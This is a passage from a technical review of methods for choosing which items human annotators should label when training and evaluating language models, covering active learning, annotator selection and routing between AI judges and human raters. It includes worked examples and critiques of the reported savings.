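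A precise average may also be the wrong goal. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers a developer who collects labels until the evidence is strong enough to approve a new version of a model. Neyman allocation can be a poor choice here because it may rarely label the prompts where a bad result would most delay the decision.

### Choosing judgments to train a model

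Training needs a different rule, because a judgment is useful only if it changes the model's predictions. *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?* (Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé, 2023) proposes an algorithm called DAAL (disagreement-aware active learning). It uses a task model, which predicts the distribution of labels people would give an item, and an entropy predictor, which estimates only how spread out those labels would be.

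The developer first picks a small random set of items, collects several judgments on each, calculates the entropy of the judgments, and trains the entropy predictor on the results. Those judgments also serve as the task model's first training data. From then on, the algorithm scores every item x by

|H(f(x)) − h(x)|,

where H(f(x)) is the entropy of the task model's prediction and h(x) is the predicted human entropy. The developer buys one judgment on the item with the largest gap, adds it to the training data, and repeats. The same item can come up more than once. To save computing time, Baumler and colleagues retrained the task model only after every ten judgments.

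A large gap can mean that the model is unsure about something people agree on, or confident about something they disagree on. In the earlier example, entropy sampling would choose items A and B, while DAAL would choose B and C. DAAL would skip A because the model already predicts the even split there.

Baumler and colleagues tested DAAL by hiding the votes in existing datasets and revealing them one at a time. The items were social media comments rated on five-point scales for three aspects of hate speech, and Wikipedia comments rated for toxicity. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of ratings, and counted how many judgments each method needed to get within 5% of DAAL's best result.

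Annotators disagreed most about whether a comment dehumanizes people. Two randomly chosen annotators gave different ratings on this question 69% of the time. Entropy sampling did clearly worse than random choice here. DAAL needed about 566 judgments, while random choice, the best competing method, needed 1,022. On a less disputed question, whether a comment calls for genocide, entropy sampling beat random choice, but neither matched DAAL's best result. On Wikipedia toxicity, DAAL needed 4–11% more judgments than entropy sampling.

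The entropy predictor needed little data. In a test with 25, 100 and 200 items, about 100 was close to the best choice. But at three judgments each, 100 random items took up 300 of DAAL's 566 judgments on the dehumanization question, which is more than half. The algorithm chose only the remaining 266 or so.

The average saving is also smaller than reported. Baumler and colleagues report that DAAL reduces the judgments needed by at least 24% on average, but in their results the best competitor on each task needed at least 23% more judgments than DAAL on average, which makes the saving about 19%. They also chose the size of DAAL's starting set based on the results. However, a developer wouldn't know in advance whether random choice or entropy sampling was the stronger competitor for a new task, and DAAL was never far behind the better of the two.

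### Do evenly divided items need any judgments?

Baumler and colleagues argue that an item on which people agree completely needs at most one judgment, an item on which they disagree completely needs none, and only the items in between benefit from several. The claim about complete disagreement holds for their task because a model that has learned nothing about an item tends to spread its prediction evenly across the possible answers. If people's answers are also evenly spread, the prediction is already right, and a single judgment would only push it towards the answer that person gave.

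This depends on knowing that people are evenly divided, which the entropy predictor can only estimate, and on what "completely" means. On a five-point scale, complete disagreement would mean equal numbers of people at every point, an entropy of 2.32 bits. If half the annotators choose 1 and half choose 5, the entropy is only 1 bit, the same as if half choose 2 and half choose 3. DAAL compares only the amount of entropy, so a model that predicted an even split between 2 and 3 would have a gap of zero on an item that splits people evenly between 1 and 5. As with variance, a model that had the right spread but the wrong majority would also have a gap of zero. In practice, training on similar items may correct such mistakes, but the selection rule doesn't prioritize the items where they occur.

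The claim fails when the developer wants to know who disagrees. Suppose the population consists of two equal groups. On one item, everyone in the first group says yes and everyone in the second says no. On another item, each group is evenly split. The overall vote on both items is 50/50, and a model that predicts this is right, so DAAL would collect no more judgments on either, even though only the first item shows a conflict between the groups.

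Finding such patterns takes many votes. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other say yes, a developer needs about 50 votes from each group to reduce the standard error of the difference to 10 percentage points, half the gap. To learn why the groups disagree, the developer would also have to ask annotators for their reasons or vary the item and see what changes the result.

The square-root rule does the opposite and gives an evenly divided item more judgments than any other, because p(1 − p) is largest at an even split. Neither rule is mistaken, because they serve different purposes. An estimate of average approval has to use the recorded votes, which are noisiest on divided items, while a trained model can predict an even split without any votes on that item.

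### More items or more people per item?

So far the set of items has been fixed. Often it is only a sample of what a model might produce, and then the developer can also choose between collecting more judgments per item and covering more items. Suppose the 100 answers come from a much larger collection with the same mix, and that 95% of people approve of each agreed answer. Approval rates then vary between answers with a variance of 0.032, and votes on a single answer vary by 0.088 on average. For N answers with K judgments each, the variance of the estimated average is

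0.032/N + 0.088/(N × K).

With 500 judgments, the second term is the same however the developer divides them, and the first is smallest when N is as large as possible. Five judgments on each of 100 answers give a standard error of 2.2 points, while one judgment on each of 500 answers gives 1.6. Judging new answers instead of judging the same ones again therefore cuts the variance by about half, much more than the square-root rule can.

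The result can be different when the goal is to compare two models. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated votes based on five sets of human labels. One simulated model answered exactly as people do, and the other did the same except that 30% of its distribution of answers was random noise. They looked for the smallest budget, from 100 to 50,000 judgments, that reliably showed the first model to be better. The table gives the best design at that budget for two ways of scoring a model. Accuracy checks whether the model's most common answer matches the majority's, and the other score measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from people's. The number of items is approximate where the budget doesn't divide evenly.

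| Dataset | Best design for accuracy | Best design for matching the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 items × 1 person | 8 items × 120 people |
| DICES chatbot safety | 1,000 items × 1 person | 6 items × 80 people |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 1,250 items × 2 people | 7 items × 140 people |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 items × 1 person | 6 items × 40 people |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 5 items × 100 people | 1 item × 240 people |

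For accuracy, it was usually best to have one or two people judge each item and to cover as many items as possible. For matching the distribution, it was best to have dozens or hundreds of people judge each of a few items, and this took a smaller budget on four of the five datasets. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often needed to capture the range of opinion, and that around 1,000 judgments in total can be enough. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that collecting up to 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible at a fixed budget.

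One item, or even eight, is too few for comparing real chatbots. Those designs work in the simulation because the worse model is worse in the same general way on every item, so almost any item will reveal it. A real model might do well on job tweets and badly on medical questions, and a test with eight items could easily miss that. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of noise or check the designs with newly collected data. The advice also changes with the statistic. When they looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest difference, the best number of people per item for matching the distribution was between one and eight.

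Treating each judgment as independent is also a problem because the same people usually judge many items, and one annotator's unusual strictness affects all of that person's judgments. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), resampled real votes while keeping track of who had cast them. On the toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the number of judgments needed to compare models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, though one person per item was still the best design. On DICES, the best design for accuracy changed from one person per conversation in the earlier simulation to 40. This may be partly because DICES has only 350 conversations, so a design with thousands of items has to reuse them.

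Spreading a fixed number of judgments over more people can make the estimated average much more precise. Suppose annotators' approval rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If five people supply all 500 judgments, the differences between annotators alone contribute a standard error of 10/√5 ≈ 4.5 points to the estimated average. If 50 people supply ten judgments each, this error falls to 10/√50 ≈ 1.4 points. No division of judgments among items can remove it, so a developer may gain more from recruiting extra annotators than from predicting which items they'll disagree about.

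### Asking again about the same item

Each additional judgment on an item usually adds less than the one before. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, used three sets of dialogues in which three people had labelled the emotion in each line. They hid one person's label and measured how much the other two labels helped predict it. Revealing the second label improved the prediction only 32–38% as much as revealing the first.

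*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) presents a method for choosing between a second judgment on an old item and a first judgment on a new one. The method estimates the chance that each item's current label is correct and sends people the items with the lowest estimates. For an item that already has judgments, the estimate is a weighted average of the classifier's probability for the current label, the probability implied by each annotator's vote, and 1/K, where K is the number of possible labels. More trustworthy annotators get more weight. For a new item, the method averages only the classifier's highest probability and 1/K.

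Suppose there are two possible labels, the weights are equal, annotators are right 90% of the time, and the classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. The item with the lower score comes first. A new item scores (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65. If one annotator has already labeled an item "yes", it scores (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.73, so the new item comes first. If that annotator said "no" instead, the item's current label becomes "no" and it scores (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.53, so it comes before the new item.

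In Goh and Mueller's experiments on robot sensor data and small photographs, this method produced more accurate classifiers than random choice or entropy sampling. When they simulated annotators with different error rates, allowing repeated judgments was never worse than always labelling new items, and it became vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. Researchers have found agreement rates of 63–77% for preferences, which would correspond to error rates of about 13–25% if every disagreement were a mistake.

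The method assumes that each item has one correct label, but many disagreements about preferences aren't mistakes. Goh and Mueller say that another judgment is less useful on an item that many people have already judged and still disagree about. Their formula doesn't fully reflect this. If equally trusted annotators are split 5/5 on a yes/no item and the classifier gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.5, the same as after a 1/1 split. That is normally the lowest score a yes/no item can have, so the item would stay at the front of the queue however many people had judged it.

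*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) also treats differing labels as errors to remove, and suggests that asking the same annotator again can provide some of the benefit of asking several. This may catch slips, but it can't reveal differences between people. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticizes both this habit and the opposite one of treating all variation as meaningful, since a set of labels usually contains both errors and real differences. Repeat ratings on a small random set of items would help a developer find out whether errors or real differences are more common.

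### Choosing whom to ask

When annotators differ in predictable ways, the developer can choose whom to ask as well as which item to ask about. In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) used a model with a separate output for each annotator, like the one Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had used to predict disagreement. Wang and Plank compared five ways to choose the next judgments: at random, by how unsure the model is about one annotator's answer, by how unsure it is about the group's combined answer, by the variance of the predicted votes, and by the sum of the individual and group uncertainties.

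Selecting items by individual uncertainty can give different results from selecting them by group uncertainty. If the model is 95% sure that one annotator will say yes and 95% sure that another will say no, it has little uncertainty about either person but is completely unsure about the group. This item would be selected only under the group measure.

Wang and Plank tested these rules on 1,120 tweets about Brexit, each labelled by the same six people, and on the Gab posts. Group uncertainty generally worked well, though on the tweets random choice was slightly better for learning how much people disagree. The results levelled off after the model had seen about 30% of the labels, and by then one rule had reached 94% of the score from full training. Wang and Plank base their claim that the method saves up to 70% of the budget on this result. However, on the Gab posts there was no obvious difference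 between the five rules, including random choice, in predicting the majority's label. Much of the saving there seems to come from the full dataset being larger than the model needed.

van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tried to give minority views more weight. After choosing an item, they bought one judgment on it, using one of three rules to select the annotator. The first picks the person who has most often given the label that is rarest so far. The second picks the person whose earlier items were least like the new one. The third picks the person whose record of items and labels is least like those of the other available annotators.

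The savings were clearest on a larger version of DICES, which has 990 conversations with about 73 judgments each. The three rules needed 30–38% fewer judgments than training on the full dataset, while ordinary active learning, which requested every available judgment on each chosen conversation, saved almost nothing. Picking the annotator at random saved 37%, so the saving came from requesting judgments one at a time rather than from choosing the right person.

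The choice of person affected what the model learned. The second rule raised its F1 score for predicting the majority's label from 53 to between 61 and 63. The third rule gave the best results for the tenth of annotators whom the model predicted least accurately, reducing the average distance between them and the model's predictions from 0.45 to 0.37. But it made predictions for the population as a whole worse, increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.14. On two other datasets, with only three or four judgments per item, choosing the annotator made little difference, probably because there were so few people to choose from.

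van der Meer and colleagues warn that seeking out rare labels can give too much weight to very small minorities or to careless annotators. It also distorts the recorded vote. If one person in ten would call a reply unsafe and the developer deliberately asks equal numbers of likely objectors and likely supporters, the votes may come out 50/50. To recover the true 90/10 split, the developer has to know how common each kind of annotator is and reweight their votes accordingly. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests using existing datasets to learn which kinds of annotators differ on which kinds of items, and then spending the budget on those items. That could reduce the number of judgments needed to study a known difference between groups, but a developer would still need some randomly chosen annotators to notice a difference that the earlier data didn't contain.

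## Which items should go to people and which to an AI judge?

An AI judge costs much less than a person, so a developer can have it label most items and pay people to label the rest. This is called routing. A developer has two reasons to send a pair of answers to people: the judge has probably labeled it wrong, or people will probably disagree about it. One more human label helps much more in the first case than in the second.

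Suppose the judge prefers answer A on two pairs. On the first, only 5% of people prefer A, so a single person's vote would correct the label 95% of the time. On the second, 60% of people prefer A. The judge's label already matches the majority, and replacing it with one person's vote would give the minority's answer 40% of the time. Learning what people think of the second pair takes several votes, so a router that looks for disputes needs more votes per item than one that looks for the judge's mistakes.

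### Correcting the labels that don't fit

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a project at Microsoft, look for labels that don't fit the judge's usual pattern. First, a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o labels every pair, working from a short description of the task and the criteria for a good answer. The team then trains a reward model on those labels and measures how far it supports each one:

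Δ = r(answer the judge chose) − r(answer the judge rejected).

A reward model can help check the labels it was trained on because it mostly learns patterns that recur across many labels. If GPT-4o is right about the easy pairs, those patterns will mostly come from correct labels, and a label that contradicts them will get a low or negative Δ even though the model was trained on it.

The method then ranks the pairs by Δ and finds two bends in the resulting curve, an upper one called the elbow and a lower one called the knee. Labels above the elbow are mostly right, and those below the knee are the most doubtful. If Δ is so negative that the reward model supports the opposite answer about as strongly as it supports the labels above the elbow, the method flips the label without human review. People start with the pairs just above this flipping threshold. With an elbow at Δ = 3, for example,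 the method would keep a label with Δ = 5, flip one with Δ = −4, and send one with Δ = −2.9 to a person.

The next training set combines the human labels with the AI labels that the reward model supports most. Each human label appears four times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh it. The team leaves out many of the doubtful pairs in the middle of the ranking at first, then adds them in later rounds as the labels improve. It trains a new reward model on this set, ranks the pairs again and sends another batch to people. Each batch is 4% of a random quarter of the dataset, so six rounds use human labels on 6% of the whole. The last reward model then labels everything.

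Adding human labels on a small share of the data raised preference accuracy, which is how often the reward model picks the answer that the human label favours. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the data (roughly 9,700 labels instead of 161,000). On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7% (roughly 6,500 instead of 93,000).

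The human labels did little by themselves. In a test with a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. The same number of human labels raised accuracy only to 75.8% when the team neither repeated them nor left out doubtful AI labels, and accuracy reached 75.7% without any human labels.

### The edited human labels

When the method called for a human label in these experiments, it took one from the existing dataset instead of asking a person. Xu and colleagues had already edited those labels. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped the ones it rejected, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. All the accuracy figures above measure agreement with the edited labels.

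Their reason is that earlier research had found many wrong labels in both datasets, some of which they blame on the annotators' heavy workload. These errors are hard to tell apart from the doubtful pairs that RLTHF sends to people, so the method would keep collecting wrong labels and training on them. They argue that this would penalise RLTHF unfairly, because annotators with far fewer pairs to judge would make fewer mistakes.

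To check the edit, they trained language models on the original and edited labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's answers with those of a model that had no preference training. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on edited labels won 55.7% of comparisons and the one trained on the original labels won 51.0%. On TL;DR, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%, a gap that could easily be chance with 4,000 test prompts. The HH-RLHF result is evidence that training on more consistent labels produces a model whose answers one AI judge picks more often. The result could have been the same even if the labels that were flipped had been the sincere views of a minority.

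The number of flipped labels is also about what ordinary disagreement would produce. At the 63% agreement rate reported for helpful and harmless answers, between 24% and 37% of all votes go against the majority, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. At the 73–77% reported for summaries, the range is roughly 13–27%. So all the labels flipped in both edits could be minority votes. Neither these rates nor a reward model can show whether the minority voters made a mistake or meant their choice.

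If many of the flipped labels were sincere disagreement, the experiment replaced real annotators with a simulated one who nearly always gives the more predictable answer. Real people would contradict the reward model more often on the pairs it sends them, and the method would repeat each contradicting label four times in the next training set. Accuracy would probably rise more slowly, so 6% likely underestimates the human labels needed.

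If the team also edited the test labels at the same rate, and the model's errors are unrelated to the edits, then 89.6% agreement with the edited labels corresponds to about 70% agreement with the annotators' original answers (0.896 × 0.75 + 0.104 × 0.25). That is respectable for data on which people disagree so much. But Xu and colleagues describe the result as matching full human annotation, when it matches human annotation after a model has removed the answers it rated unlikely. A developer who wanted to know where people differ would have lost much of the evidence before the first round.

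### Predicting which human labels will help

The Allen Institute for AI built a router that predicts how good a reward model would be if people labelled certain kinds of pairs and GPT-4 labelled the others (Miranda, 2024, *Hybrid preferences*). The router doesn't look for doubtful labels.

The team created MultiPref because they needed both human and GPT-4 labels for the same pairs. They mixed the two kinds of labels in different ways, trained a reward model on each mixture, and recorded its score on RewardBench. For each mixture, they counted how many of the pairs labeled by people had a given feature, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers. They then fitted a quadratic regression to predict the score from these counts. Its squared terms allow the benefit of sending people more pairs of one kind to level off or reverse. A developer can then compare many possible mixtures without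 training a reward model for each, and use the one with the best predicted score.

On MultiPref, using human labels for about 37% of pairs and AI labels for the rest worked better than using human labels for all of them, and Miranda reports similar patterns on other datasets. Human labels tended to help most when a prompt raised moderate safety concerns or made a moderately complex request. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need human labels, while the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for GPT-4.

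The weak point is that the regression learns what raises a RewardBench score, and the team also used RewardBench to judge the final mixtures. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 open reward models and finds that improving from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench doesn't reliably bring better scores on seven newer benchmarks. RewardBench also accepts only one answer per pair, so nothing in the router's training favors human labels that record a real division of opinion.

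Skywork's pipeline uses human labels to find the reward model's mistakes and AI judges to supply most of the extra labels. For each human-labelled pair that the reward model gets wrong, the pipeline retrieves up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. When the reward model gets a pair right, the pipeline retrieves fewer as the model's confidence rises, with up to four at a probability of 0.6 and only one at 0.9. Language models then label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

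### Checking a model against itself

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar et al., 2026) uses a model's consistency with itself to decide which of its labels need checking. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the consistency score is the share that reach the same final answer. If six of the eight end in 42, the score is 6/8. In each pair, the preferred solution has the most common answer and the rejected solution has the rarest. Pairs that score below a threshold are candidates for checking, starting with the lowest. The best threshold was about four or five out of eight.

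A model can also make the same mistake eight times, so CoAct uses part of its budget to check high-scoring pairs. It picks the problems that look least like those the model has already solved correctly, judging by the model's internal representation of them. In the last round of training for a small Llama model, 83–87% of the labels on these pairs were wrong, compared with 70–74% when the least consistent high-scoring pairs were chosen instead.

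The Llama model's score on a grade-school mathematics test rose from 23.5% to 43.6% after four rounds of 300 checks each. On competition problems, where the model had started below 5%, CoAct at first did worse than other selection methods, probably because too many of the model's own labels were wrong.

These results are weak evidence about human feedback, because no people took part. GPT-5 did the checking and was given the correct answers, and the problems came from mathematics and physics, where solutions have a right answer. Preferences between chatbot answers have no such answer to count. When Ni and colleagues sampled a language model's verdict repeatedly on more subjective questions, its consistency poorly predicted whether people agreed.

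### Escalating when the judge is unsure

The simplest router needs only a measure of the judge's confidence. It keeps the judge's label if the confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the item to a person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, lists this kind of delegation as one way to combine human and AI raters.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested sending human raters only the items an AI rater was unsure about. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI rater with a search engine judged every sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the majority vote of human raters on 80.6%, so using human labels for every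 sentence would have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Using human labels for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The team chose the threshold on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly too high.

The result also depended on what the raters saw. When they could read the search results and quotations the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Also showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much, which is a particular problem on sentences where the AI is unsure.

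*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set a threshold so that the judge agrees with people at a rate the developer picks, such as 90%. A threshold chosen by trial and error has no such guarantee on new items. The method needs a few hundred human-labelled pairs. It starts with a very strict threshold, counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs it accepts, and calculates the highest plausible true rate given the small sample. For a 90% target, it then loosens the threshold step by step and stops before that upper bound passes 10%. With 200 accepted pairs, it would allow up to 14 disagreements (7%), which leaves a margin for luck. At least nine times in ten, the resulting threshold achieves the chosen agreement rate on new pairs of the same kind.

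A good confidence measure lets the AI judge label more of the items. Language models are overconfident about preferences, so Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times with different examples of human choices and average its probabilities. They also try cheaper models first and pass only the harder pairs to GPT-4. On real chatbot conversations, the AI judges labelled 63.2% of pairs and left the rest unlabelled, and they met the target of 85% agreement with people in 91% of runs.

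*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a less cautious rule. They show the judge each pair in both orders, because judges can favour an answer for its position, and measure uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged probability. To keep errors below 10%, they add 0.1 to a total for each correct label among the accepted calibration pairs and subtract 0.9 for each error. A threshold is acceptable if the total is at least 1, which allows 19 errors in 200 accepted pairs. The guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over many possible calibration sets, rather than with high probability for the one the developer has. In their tests with a 10% limit, the error rate was 9.7–9.9%.

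Both guarantees assume that new items resemble the calibration items, though Jung and colleagues' guarantee still held when they calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another. Both guarantees also apply to the average over everything the judge accepts. If 5% of the accepted pairs concern self-harm and the judge is wrong on half of them, those errors add only 2.5 percentage points to the overall error rate, and the threshold can still pass.

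When the costs of mistakes and human reviews are known, they can be used to set the threshold for sending items to people. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, it is worth escalating any item that the AI judge has more than a 10% chance of getting wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small model to estimate this chance for AI content moderators, using the moderator's probabilities, stated confidence and reports of uncertainty. In one test with GPT-4o mini, trusting every decision cost $127 in missed errors. Escalating based on the probabilities alone cost at least $132 in reviews and missed errors, while escalating based on the trained model's estimate cost $38.

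### Is the judge wrong, or are people divided?

None of these routers measures disagreement among people directly, and they differ in what they find instead.

| Router | What sends an item to a person | What it mainly detects |
|---|---|---|
| RLTHF | The judge's label doesn't fit its other labels | Probable mistakes by the judge |
| Hybrid Preferences | Human labels on items of this kind raise the predicted benchmark score | Kinds of items where human labels train a better reward model |
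| CoAct | The model's solutions conflict, or the problem is unfamiliar | Probable wrong answers |
| Confidence threshold | The judge is unsure | Probable mismatches with the human label |

A confidence threshold comes closest to detecting disputes among people. A mismatch between the AI judge and a human label is a less reliable sign, because it can mean either that the judge is wrong or that people disagree. If people split 60/40 on an item, even a judge that always gives the majority's answer will contradict a randomly chosen person 40% of the time.

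There is some evidence that AI judges make more errors on items people disagree about. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and an AI judge matched the most common label much more often when all five agreed. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a label chosen by only two of five people is an unreliable standard. Jung and colleagues collected three to five votes per pair and found that the majority's share averaged 81.5% on pairs the judge left for people and 90.2% on pairs it decided itself. The pairs left for people were more disputed, but most people still agreed about them. On the pairs the judge decided, nearly a tenth of the votes dissented, and the router would never have collected those votes. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge named a winner about as often on MultiPref's diverging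 pairs as on agreed ones, which also suggests that a confidence test would leave many disputed pairs with the judge.

Bachar and colleagues try to record why their AI moderator is uncertain. It can answer that the evidence is inconclusive, which sends the item to a senior reviewer, or that the policy doesn't cover the case, which prompts a change to the policy. This division is sensible, but it relies on the model's own account of its uncertainty. The team tested whether these answers reduced costs, but didn't check whether reviewers disagreed about the items.

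*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the judge's uncertainty about how people would label an item from disagreement among the people themselves. The judge predicts how a panel would split, and a regression estimates how many human labels that prediction is worth. Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two items, and each prediction is worth five labels. The first item has no human labels, while the second has ten, split 5/5. Both items have 1 bit of total uncertainty, but the part that another label could reduce, called the BALD score, is 0.13 bits for the first and 0.05 for the second, so the first item goes to people.

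Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled. Choosing a tenth of the items by this score removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty, but choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well. In the regression, the judge was about equally reliable on every item, so the score relied mostly on label counts. If no item has any human labels yet, as is common when a developer starts routing, the score would rank items almost exactly as total uncertainty does. The judge's stated confidence didn't help either, because it averaged over 90 out of 100 even though the judge predicted the splits poorly.

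A divided item may still deserve a human label if the developer wants to know what a particular person thinks. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, have an AI model predict each person's choices from a profile, and spend the human labels where those predictions are likely to be worst. If p is the predicted chance that someone prefers A, and μ is the average prediction of three other models, the expected squared error is

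μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p² = (p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The first term on the right is large when the model is probably wrong about the person, and the second is large when that person's choice is hard to call. Asking the person resolves both problems. Ding and colleagues' method can also give extra weight to people whose choices the model predicts badly, because a router that only reduces the average error may leave some of them with mostly wrong labels. Models trained on AI labels alone predicted preferences less well than models trained entirely on true labels. With this weighting and true labels on 20% of comparisons, the trained models closed 75–86% of that gap. But the people in this test were synthetic personas, and real annotators may be harder to predict from a profile.

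## Does choosing items this way beat choosing at random?

Choosing which items to label sometimes works better than picking them at random, but the results conflict. Some of the largest gains in chatbot training come from choosing pairs that people would mostly agree on, which is nearly the opposite of directing feedback to the items they disagree about.

The usual test compares a method that chooses its items with a random baseline, giving both the same number of labels. Random choice has the advantages of taking no computing time and producing a sample that reflects the range of prompts in the pool. To beat it, a method that favours one kind of item has to gain more from those items than it loses by neglecting the others.

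### A third fewer labels on summaries

Melo and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for selection because their labels came from people. Their pool held 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries that people had already compared, and they revealed the vote on a pair only after a method chose it. Their method, BAL-PM, needed about 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict people's votes equally well. It needed 68% fewer when they tested the same models on summaries of news articles, which weren't in the pool.

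BALD, which looks for pairs on which an ensemble's members contradict each other, did no better than random choice on Reddit. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct, so it spent many labels on the same posts. BAL-PM adds a term for variety:

score = BALD + β × [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d].

D(x) reflects how far prompt x is from its nearest neighbours in the whole dataset, and n(x) is the number of prompts within that distance that the method has already chosen. The language model represents each prompt in d dimensions, ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and β sets how much variety matters. A prompt scores highly if it is in a sparse region where the method has chosen few prompts. The counts change after every pick, so the next pick in the same batch tends to come from a different region.

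The saving may be smaller on other data. The Reddit pool has only about 14,000 distinct prompts, with six to seven pairs for each, so random selection often picks the same post repeatedly. BAL-PM would have less repetition to avoid in a pool with one pair per prompt, although the team found that both terms of the score contribute.

A 33% saving in labels also reflects only a small improvement in the model's predictions. The loss on the Reddit test set stays between roughly 0.61 and 0.63 for most of the experiment, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. With a learning curve that flat, a tiny difference in loss corresponds to thousands of labels. Encouragingly, the saving was 31–33% with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. But the team measured only how well the preference model predicted votes, and didn't train a chatbot with it.

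### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the most informative pairs are near-ties, where the two answers' scores are almost equal. Their goal is a reward model that picks the right winner for every pair. For each pair, the current model has an estimated score gap and a confidence interval around it. If the whole interval is above zero, the winner is clear, however wide the interval. Their practical rule therefore picks the pair with the most

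remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|.

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 with a half-width of 2, and another has a gap of 0.2 with a half-width of 0.5. A rule based only on interval width would choose the first pair. This formula gives the first pair a score of −1 and the second a score of 0.3, so the second pair ranks higher.

There is also a proof of how many labels the near-tie rule can save. In its example, there are d unrelated kinds of pairs, all with a true gap of 1 except for one with a small gap ε. A rule that considers only the width of the intervals spreads its labels almost evenly across the kinds, much as random choice would, and needs on the order of d/ε² labels to settle the hardest kind. The near-tie rule stops collecting labels for each kind once that kind is settled, so it needs only on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 kinds and a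 small gap of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

For pairs in general, the main term in their bound is

ρ* = min over allocations of max over pairs of (variance of the estimated gap / gap²),

where an allocation is the share of labels that each pair receives, and the variance is the one that allocation would give per label. Halving the smallest gap can therefore quadruple the labels needed. They show that no method can improve on this term by more than a constant factor, as long as the true gaps aren't too large.

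Under the Bradley-Terry model, a near-tie is a pair that divides people about evenly, so this result is the closest thing to a theoretical argument for asking about disputes. It also shows how many votes that can take. If only a pair's own votes could settle it, a developer would need about 100 votes to be fairly confident of a 60/40 majority and about 10,000 for a 51/49 one. No number of votes would settle an exact tie, and the proof assumes there are none. Getting every winner right is a demanding goal, and it's hard to see why a developer would collect thousands of votes to learn which of two almost equally popular answers is ahead.

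On Anthropic's human-labelled data, the near-tie rule predicted held-out votes more accurately than random choice and four other methods, averaged over 50 runs. Zhao and Jun also used the resulting reward models to pick the best of eight answers. Two other reward models mostly scored these picks higher than the other methods' picks, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. Each pair in this dataset has only one recorded vote, so the experiment couldn't test asking about a close pair repeatedly, where the theory predicts the largest savings.

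Picking the pair with the smallest estimated gap and ignoring the interval works less well. On the Anthropic data, this form of uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually caught up. In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, it settled far fewer pairs than random choice did. The hard pairs were all variations on one theme, and the rule kept selecting them and gathered little information about the rest.

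### Random choice in online training

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection while training language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the online version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge compares some of them, and training makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

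The selection rule has two steps. It first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated from how improbable the model's own answers are on average. From these, it picks the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implicit reward, which is how much more likely training has made an answer. The rule therefore selects prompts that the model is uncertain about, but pairs that it already separates clearly. It doesn't select for near-ties or for disagreement among people.

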